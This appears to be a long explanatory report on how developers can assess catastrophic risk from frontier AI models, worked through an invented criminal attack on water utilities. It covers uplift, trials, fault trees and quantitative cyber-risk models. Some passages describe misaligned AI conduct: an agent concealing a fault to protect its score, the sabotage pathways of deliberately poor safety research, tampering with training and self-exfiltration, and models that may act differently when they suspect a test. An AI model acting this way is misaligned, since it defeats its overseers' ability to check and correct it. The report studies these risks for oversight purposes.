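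These results also show how an average can hide extreme outcomes. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition all had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but their chances of catastrophe ranged from 16.6% to 21.5%. The margins of error overlap, so some of that gap may be noise, but scenarios with the same average can still differ in their chance of catastrophe. For example, a scenario that is certain to reach level 3 has the same average as one with a 60% chance of level 3 and a 20% chance each of levels 1 and 5, but only the second can end in catastrophe.

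The steps on the scale are also very unequal. A 1% chance of a million deaths is 10,000 expected deaths, about a hundred times the toll of an event certain to kill 99 people. A developer that reports only an average score for the water attack omits this information, so an entry should give the chance of each level of harm, or at least describe the worst credible case.

The survey's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks includes the chance of a $100 billion loss, so it is not the chance of a million deaths alone. Readers can't add up the 24 figures, because one disaster could belong to several of the risks. A developer also could not use the 21% in its entry for the water utilities, because the category runs from state weapons programmes to lone criminals and the figure covers AI systems in general rather than the contribution of one model.

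The estimates may also be too high, because Saeri and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI risks, not for a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were judging a far larger disaster, with about 800 million deaths.

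Saeri and colleagues say their figures are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This margin is wide, because a true value of 1.2% would be within an order of magnitude of 12%.

The survey is better evidence about which risks an assessment should include than about how likely they are. A developer that leaves out a risk this many informed people consider potentially catastrophic should explain why. The survey doesn't show whether any particular safeguard works, because the researchers did not ask about that.

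### People who never use the system

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They rated users as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, along with "affected stakeholders" such as members of the public who may never use the system. They placed most of the responsibility on governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The people who write a risk assessment would therefore mostly not be the ones harmed by its mistakes. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, and it gives an auditor a reason to check the developer's list of affected parties.

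Their definition of vulnerability would not produce a good list for the water utilities. It combines sensitivity to harm with exposure, which is how much a party's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems. A resident who has never used an AI system has almost no exposure by this definition but would still lose water.

Chin's distinction between harm to those involved in an activity and harm to outsiders is also difficult to apply. Chin puts chemical and biological attacks in the first group, though most of their victims would have had no part in the activity.

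It works better to start from whatever the attack would damage. The developer can ask who depends on the water supply, how long they could manage without it, and who depends on them in turn. For the invented attack, the answers might look like this:

| Affected party | How the outage reaches them | What changes in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | No safe water at home | The number affected becomes the whole population served |
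| Dialysis patients | Treatment needs large amounts of purified water | A few days' outage can kill |
| Hospitals | They cancel treatment or move patients | Harm spreads to patients outside the region |
| Fire services | Hydrants lose pressure | Deaths and property losses from unrelated fires count |
| Businesses | They close or cut production | Economic losses rise, though some may not count as property damage under SB 53 |

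Once hospitals are on the list, the developer can ask them how long their reserves would last, which replaces a guess about severity with evidence. The developer also knows whom to warn if it detects an attack.

### Risks that company frameworks leave out

Companies' risk frameworks leave out some risks, which Andrew Maynard, who studies risk, calls "orphan risks" in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026). Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four filters that determine which risks a company includes when it writes its own framework: whether it can measure the risk, how severe the harm is, whether anyone can audit the risk, and how much addressing it would weaken the company's competitive position. Maynard calls the gap between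 the risks a company selects and those that regulators select for it the "safety differential".

Maynard's main example is persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe. OpenAI made it one of four tracked risks in December 2023, with its own scale from low to critical, and removed it in April 2025. The risk returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators. The law had changed in between, but Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown.

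This is good evidence that regulation affects which risks a company publicly takes responsibility for. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI neglected persuasion, because the company had said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. OpenAI dropped its published thresholds and the commitments attached to them, and its new framework only partly restores them. The framework estimates severity and probability for the other three risks it covers, but OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. In the survey, 22% of the experts put disinformation and influence among their top three concerns, which is some reason to want more than this.

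Companies have a reasonable case for a narrow scope. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company fully tracks only risks that it can measure and that existing tools could not already produce. Anthropic also wants its policy to concentrate on the most central measures, and deals with other harms elsewhere. A list of every possible harm would probably contain many shallow entries, and auditors would have less time for each. Some risks in the survey, such as concentration of power, also arise largely from market structure, and no safeguard on a model would remove them.

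But OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable can exclude a grave danger because nobody has found a good test for it. A slow loss of public trust would also be hard to classify as immediate or irremediable, however much damage it did. A narrow scope is therefore much easier to justify when the company publishes what it left out, why, and who is responsible for those risks instead. A developer might be right to leave the water attack out of its catastrophic-risk assessment because 70 casualties fall below its threshold, but it should still record that estimate and name the team that will deal with the threat.

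## How much does the AI system add to the danger?

The developer estimates the model's "uplift", the term many researchers use for how much a model adds to attackers' capabilities, by comparing what the attackers could do with and without it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt by the criminal group to cut off a region's water has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model and a 4 in 1,000 chance with it. The model makes success four times as likely, but the increase is only 3 in 1,000. A developer could alarm readers by reporting only the fourfold increase or reassure them by reporting only the 3 in 1,000, so an entry should give the chance of success both with and without the model. The same fourfold increase would matter much less if the starting chance were 1 in a million, and far more if it were 1 in 10.

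### Choosing the baseline

The "without" figure depends on what the criminals would use instead. That might be no AI at all, search engines alone, AI models from some earlier year, or every rival model now available. Suppose the invented 1 in 1,000 assumes search engines alone, and a rival's model would also raise the group's chance to 4 in 1,000. The developer's model then adds 3 in 1,000 compared with search engines and nothing compared with the rival's model. If an estimate doesn't state its baseline, readers can't tell which comparison it uses.

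The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in people's performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute uses it for assistance with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. Many companies' capability thresholds, the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards, also don't make clear whether the person used for comparison already has access to AI.

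The table compares thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which have the most developed wording, with Meta's general test. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries are based on the policies quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which predates OpenAI's planned rewrite of its framework.

| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
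| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
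| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of a threat without human help | None |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources in ways that add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Meta | "Substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | None |

Comparing each model with a baseline fixed in a past year shows how small increases between models add up. If a company compared each model only with its predecessor, it could release ten models, each slightly more helpful than the last, and never find a meaningful increase. But a fixed baseline gets harder to recreate over time. To reproduce the conditions of 2021, for example, researchers have to block the AI summaries in search results, and they can't remove what people have already learned from chatbots.

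Under its earlier framework, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a very helpful model could stay below the threshold if another tool offered the same help. Meta's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* drops that exemption. Meta still has to decide how much help is "substantial". It also tests a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies' models. Those results are useful context, but an auditor should check that Meta doesn't use them as the baseline for deciding what is substantial.

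### From exam questions to trials with people

Developers rely on several kinds of evidence, and the weakest is the question benchmark. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models at the time scored 55% to 61% on their own. A company that published only the models' own scores would greatly exaggerate how much they helped novices.

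Models used to score below experts on biology benchmarks, which suggested that they were unlikely to replace an expert. Luca Righetti, who studies AI risks, wrote for METR (2026) that models now score higher than experts on most of these benchmarks, so companies can no longer use them alone to rule out the danger.

Expert red-teaming is somewhat better. Specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge whether the help would work, but they have to guess what people could have done without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an exercise in which Anthropic relied on similar guesses for its Mythos 5.2 model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours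 without Mythos 5.2.

In agent tests, the model does the work itself using software tools. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data. In cybersecurity, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Results like this matter for the water utilities because the criminals could hand much of the attack to the model, but the results don't show what the criminals could do without it.

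In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without AI and measure how both groups perform, so any difference beyond chance should come from the AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

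A developer assessing the water attack would have much less evidence. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares teams in a hacking competition with one main subject, the researcher, who used an AI hacking tool. The researcher had a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience. One person's results can't show how much the tool would help a typical criminal group.

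A trial of the whole attack would also be impractical. Researchers would need more than 4,000 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the hypothetical success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 4 in 1,000. They can realistically test only steps at which people succeed fairly often, and the developer then has to combine the results.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks modelling the construction of a virus from a genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour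 sessions in an equipped laboratory, but no protocols or technical help. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so the result does not prove that the models added nothing.

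The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the main one, so it deserves less weight.

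The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks. Its most important limit is that most of the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and METR notes that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. A developer could still use the trial as evidence of what novices can do without AI, but it is poor evidence that a model released in late 2026 adds little.

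A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes the null result less reassuring. It examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the core tasks, assembling pieces of DNA. The original study had recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

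Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They think future trials might find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Righetti, a senior author of the original trial, says the main obstacle is time rather than the $1.9 million cost. The trial took four people more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between, provided that developers can still tighten safeguards after release.

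Forecasters had also expected AI to help more than it did. The median forecast in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. This is a reason to be careful with experts' guesses about how much a model adds.

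Parry and colleagues also asked how a larger effect would change the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. If AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median estimate of that risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. This fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the forecast risk, because much else has to happen before an outbreak. An entry should not present uplift at one step as uplift for the whole harm pathway.

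### Did Mythos 5.2 cross the line?

Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached its threshold for known weapons. Whether they have reached the threshold for novel weapons has been harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic later concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not either.

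Mowshowitz agreed, and the published results give this view some support. No report that participants produced with any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 often overestimated how original its ideas were. But Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubted that its method would predict a sudden jump in ability. If each model improves only modestly on the last, the company can always conclude that the newest one has not yet crossed the threshold.

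Anthropic doesn't specify the decisive tests in advance because, according to its policy, AI is changing too fast. Tests do go out of date quickly. But without a trigger set beforehand, the company interprets the results when it already has a model ready to release, and an auditor can't check whether it changed its standard.

The evidence is also slow to produce. In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for the novel-weapons threshold dated from May.

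Anthropic has also changed the threshold. Its 2025 policy set the upper threshold at a model that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state weapons programmes, including by speeding up their existing work. The company's June description of Mythos 5 comes close to describing such a model. Under the wording Anthropic adopted on May 26, 2026, the model must be able to replace scarce human experts, so speeding up a team's work is not enough. Anthropic said the revision better tracked the threat it was concerned about. Mowshowitz, writing about the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that threat as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering no others. An auditor should therefore record which version of a threshold the company used and whether the model would have crossed the previous one.

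### How tests can understate the contribution

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test. If testers do it badly, they underestimate the criminals' chance of success with the model, and subtracting the baseline makes the error proportionally larger. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of success is 1 in 1,000 without the model and 4 in 1,000 with it, but testers estimate the second figure at 2 in 1,000. They would then measure the model's contribution as 1 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 1,000, underestimating the success rate by half but the contribution by two-thirds.

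Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped their novices a great deal, but they also saw signs of weak elicitation, because models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped them diagnose failed experiments. A criminal group with months to practise, or with tools that someone else had built around the model, could do better than the novices in either study.

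Meta says it sets risk ratings with "maximum elicitation in mind" and typically tests models before adding safety measures. It gives the models the tools available in the planned deployment, which may not include tools that outsiders build later. An auditor should ask how many attempts, how much computing time and which tools the testers used, and whether the results were still improving when they stopped. If they were, the results show only the minimum the model can do.

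The AI system's contribution can also look too small if people in the group without AI secretly use it, because this raises the baseline. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but Hong and colleagues found that excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

A model that recognises a test might hold back or behave better than it would for a real user. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, its more widely available version, were more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Such suspicion makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model held back. Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside tests and research into the models' internal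 workings. An auditor could check whether those sources agree with the test results.

### When every developer points to the others

A developer can accept that its model would help attackers but argue that the marginal risk is small because rival models would help them anyway. This argument has some merit, because if the criminals could get equally good help elsewhere, withdrawing one model would not protect the water utilities' customers. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. For this reason, in February 2026 it dropped its policy commitment to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its rivals did.

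But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies offer models, any one of which would raise the criminals' chance of success from the invented 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would not lower that chance. Their marginal contributions add up to zero, yet the criminals are four times as likely to succeed as they would be with no models. If a sixth company then released a model that raised the chance to 5 in 1,000, it could say that it had added only 1 in 1,000, and the next company could measure its contribution from the new baseline of 5 in 1,000.

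An auditor can test the facts behind such an argument. With its safeguards on, the rival's model may be less helpful than the developer assumes. The risk it poses may also be avoidable, since a company can tighten the filters on a model that it hosts, although nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic's policy makes the marginal argument harder to use by requiring extra disclosures about competitors, benefits and advocacy, and sometimes further approval. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic decides when these extra steps apply, so an auditor should examine any decision that they don't.

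The policy also says that Anthropic will acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small, and Mowshowitz credits the August report with covering both absolute and marginal risk. A stricter rule applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

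## By what steps could catastrophe follow?

In the invented water attack, the criminals' chance of success per attempt rises from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 when they have the model. Each figure covers everything from the start of an attempt to a region losing its water, so nobody can check it as it stands. The developer has to break the attack into steps that someone can test, estimate or dispute.

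A developer can build a harm pathway in two directions. Working forward, it starts with a hazard or an attacker's intention and asks what could happen next. Working backward, it starts with the harm and asks what must have happened first. For example, if criminals plan to use a model to cut off a water supply, working forward from their plan leads quickly to the water utility's computers. Working backward from the loss of water also leads to the electricity supply, the firm that delivers treatment chemicals, and a false alarm that makes staff shut down the plant. A developer that started with the model's hacking skills might miss these.

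### Event trees, fault trees and bow-ties

Safety engineers have standard diagrams for both directions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the diagrams' first large-scale use to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety.

An event tree works forward from a starting event. The analyst draws a branch at each point where the next step could succeed or fail, and gives each branch a probability. The table uses invented figures to follow the water attack along the path where every step succeeds. Each percentage assumes that the step before it succeeded.

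| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| The group gets into the utility's office network | 20% | 40% |
| From there, it reaches the systems that control the pumps | 10% | 10% |
| It cuts off the region's water | 5% | 10% |
| All three steps | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 |

The model doubles the chance of success at two of the three steps and makes no difference at the third, so the whole attack becomes four times as likely to succeed. A developer that tested only one step would find at most a doubling and would underestimate the model's contribution.

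An event tree covers only what follows from its starting event. It usually treats each step as either a success or a failure, so a criminal attack that stopped half the pumps would not fit on either branch.

A fault tree works backward from one unwanted outcome, called the top event. The analyst joins the causes with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. Suppose the group could get into the office network either by tricking an employee (25% chance) or through out-of-date software (20% chance), where both figures are invented. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80), or 40%. Updating the software would lower the chance only to 25%, because the other route would still be open. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the first stage of a cyberattack.

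The tree helps an analyst find the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. But it covers only the top event the analyst chose, and a basic fault tree leaves out timing. If the top event is "no water", a one-hour outage counts the same as a week-long one. The 40% also depends on the routes being independent, and they may not be if utilities that neglect their software also neglect staff training.

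A bow-tie diagram joins the two approaches around one central event, such as "criminals control the pumps". Causes fan out to the left and consequences to the right, and the analyst draws controls as barriers across the lines. Readers can easily see which controls should prevent the event and which should limit the damage. However, many bow-ties have no probabilities, and two barriers can look independent when both rely on the same supplier. The format also suits a sudden event, such as a break-in, better than a gradual one, such as a utility's staff losing the skills to run the plant without AI.

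### Misuse, misalignment, malfunction and normal operation

The water attack is deliberate misuse, but an AI system could contribute to the same outage in other ways. The examples in this table are also invented.

| Source of harm | What happens | Example at a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | A person uses the AI to do harm | The criminal group uses the model to break in |
| Misaligned action | The AI acts on a goal its developers did not intend | An AI agent running the pumps conceals a fault because reporting it would lower its performance score |
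| Malfunction | The AI fails at its intended task | The agent misreads a sensor and shuts down the treatment plant |
| Working as intended | Every system does its job, but the combined result is harmful | Purchasing systems at several utilities cut stocks of treatment chemicals to save money, and one late delivery leaves the whole region short |

The pathways differ in where they start and what would interrupt them. For example, a filter that blocks criminals' requests would not prevent harm from an agent that misreads a sensor. Chin distinguishes the pathways by whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from the AI's capability or its failure, and whether its source is a human or the AI.

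In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between harm from competence and harm from incompetence. The AI causes the first by succeeding at something people don't want, as in misuse and misaligned action, and the second by failing at something they do want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and think those harms are harder for assessors to predict because ordinary tests of accuracy and reliability are designed to detect failures.

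Harm from systems that work as intended is the easiest to leave out of an assessment. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor problems in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to be working. In the chemical-stock example, no purchasing system fails, so an analyst looking for a faulty component would find nothing to put on the tree.

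Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report lists nine pathways for misaligned action. They include doing deliberately poor work on safety research, tampering with the training of later models, running without authorisation on the company's own computers, and copying itself to computers outside the company.

None of these is a catastrophe in itself. Poor safety research, for example, might lead to harm only if the company relied on it years later to release a more dangerous model. A developer can usefully count criminals' attempts per year, but such a count is much less useful for a model that might weaken a company's safety research once, without anyone noticing. The assessment also has to explain how that sabotage would lead to people being hurt.

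### A probabilistic framework for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues set out a full procedure for finding and rating pathways. They adapted it from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use in nuclear power and aerospace to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail and how bad the result would be. Their version favours breadth over depth because they prefer a rough answer about the most important risks to a precise answer about minor ones.

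The assessors begin by recording which version of the system they are assessing, how much access they have to it, which safeguards they assume are in place, and the period that their estimates cover. They then look for hazards by working through the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories:

- Capabilities are general abilities, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is expertise in a subject, such as industrial control systems.
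- Affordances are the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act, such as a connection to the internet.
- Impact domains are the parts of the world where harm would occur, such as public infrastructure.

For each aspect, the assessors ask what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. In the water case, the assessors might leave the model's knowledge unchanged but suppose it could run commands on a network, so the criminals would no longer need to carry out its advice themselves. The assessors also consider both competence and incompetence for each aspect. In more thorough versions, they look at pairs of aspects, because knowledge of pumps, for example, is much more dangerous when combined with access to them.

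Assessors next turn each hazard into a pathway that runs from an aspect of the system, through intermediate steps, to harm in an impact domain. They can work forward with event trees and backward with fault trees. They can also use a list of "propagation operators", ways for a harm to spread or grow between steps. One is correlation, where many organisations rely on similar models and so suffer the same fault.

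The assessors then estimate severity and likelihood in broad bands. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money and other kinds of harm. Most of the nine likelihood bands span a factor of ten, and the highest runs from a 1 in 10 chance to certainty. For a pathway with several steps, the assessors estimate each step separately, allowing for how one affects the next, and combine the results. A fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

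Throughout, the assessors keep a log of their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, their possible biases, and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of testers who get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessors would record this figure as partial evidence, rather than simply entering it as the probability for that step, and explain how closely the test resembled the situation in the pathway. The log is probably the most useful part of the framework for auditors, because they can use it to check the reasoning behind a rating they may disagree with.

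The final report shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-supported estimate. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious pathway, but it has two drawbacks. Ten separate pathways at level 5 produce the same reported level as one, although together they are much more dangerous. A team that examines more scenarios is also more likely to find a high-risk one, so a careful developer could look worse than a careless one.

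Experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks up complex scenarios and documents uncertainty. Their approval is weaker evidence than similar ratings from separate teams assessing the same system would be. Wisakanto and colleagues described their tool when it was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, and they left the question of consistency to later studies. They also accept that the estimates are subjective and that no method can guarantee finding every risk.

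### A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and quantified the risk from nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to state espionage. For each kind, they calculated the expected damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the general method.

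They took the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. They kept only the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack and assumed that the attackers had to succeed at all of them. As in the invented event tree, they estimated the chance of success at each step, given success at the one before, and multiplied these chances together.

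Their best-supported model covers ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. A group of about ten people with around $1 million in resources breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. It steals and encrypts the company's data, then demands a ransom averaging about $100,000.

The researchers first used incident data, case studies and an expert's review to estimate the risk without useful AI. To estimate the effect of AI, they needed a link between test scores and real attacks. They used two sets of 40 tasks: Cybench, which contains hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task.

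The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert faced about 50 questions. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then revised their answers. The researchers combined the results using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges and calculates the total risk each time.

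This took so much work that human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware model. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where both methods were used, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The results for the other eight attacks may therefore be too low.

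With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models, and it rose most for amateur email fraud. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts' estimates reflected the possibility that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than those the researchers had used for the risk without AI, which lowered the average. This second cause is an artefact of the method, so the results are poor evidence that AI makes large companies safer.

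The researchers also estimated the risk if AI could reliably solve every task in both sets, and the totals were much higher still. AI has improved greatly since October 2025, so these estimates are probably more relevant for late 2026. No single factor explained the increase across all nine models. AI mainly made attacks more likely to succeed in some models, and more numerous or more damaging in others.

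Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, and they left out any new defences that potential victims might adopt. Assuming full access ignores the developer's safeguards, so their figures are close to estimates of inherent risk.

Anterola and colleagues use a simpler version of the same approach to compare companies' safety thresholds. They subtract expected harm without AI from expected harm with it, and their general formula allows AI to change the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They also multiply the harm by a figure for how widely the model is available. This figure is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can be higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy the model and remove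 its safeguards. They chose the input values themselves as illustrations, so the formula is more useful than the results.

Their work also shows how much the result depends on the starting data. They use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. A developer that treated the FBI figure as the worldwide total would start about 30 times lower, before making any assumptions about AI.

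### The inherent risk of the water attack

The developer can now calculate the inherent risk of the water attack. In this invented scenario, criminals make 20 attempts a year, the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, and one in four successful attacks causes more than $1 billion in damage.

20 × 0.003 × 0.25 = 0.015

The model therefore adds one extra billion-dollar event about every 67 years on average, or 0.015 a year. The first could still come next year. At this rate, the chance of at least one extra event within ten years is about 14%.

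The figure covers only what the model adds. With the same invented numbers, a billion-dollar event would happen once every 200 years without the model and once every 50 years with it.

The formula multiplies its three inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The most important input is therefore the one whose estimate could be off by the largest factor. The next table changes one input at a time, using invented ranges.

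| Input | Lower value | Higher value | One extra event every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 40 | 133 to 33 years |
| Added chance of success | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 | 667 to 7 years |
| Chance that a success costs over $1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 167 to 33 years |

The added chance of success affects the result most. It has the widest range because nobody can run a realistic trial of the whole attack, and because it combines the chances of success at several uncertain steps. If the developer overestimated the chance at each of three steps by a factor of two, its estimate for the whole attack would be eight times too high. The developer should put most of its effort into getting better evidence about these steps.

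The range for the number of attempts should perhaps be wider than it is here. Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, though this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. The calculation also assumes the model doesn't attract any new attackers. If its help raised attempts from 20 to 40 a year, it would add 0.035 events a year, or about one every 29 years.

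In Wisakanto and colleagues' bands, 0.015 events a year falls between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Damage of just over $1 billion falls in the second-lowest severity band, "tragic", although California's law treats a loss of that size as potentially catastrophic. Together these give a risk level of 5 out of 9. Varying the added chance of success across its whole range changes the frequency from one event every 667 years to one every 7, but changes the level only from 4 to 5. People can therefore disagree widely about the inputs and still reach the same rating. But the risk could also grow tenfold from 0.015 without changing the rating, so the developer should publish the estimate along with the band.

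### Missing pathways and false precision

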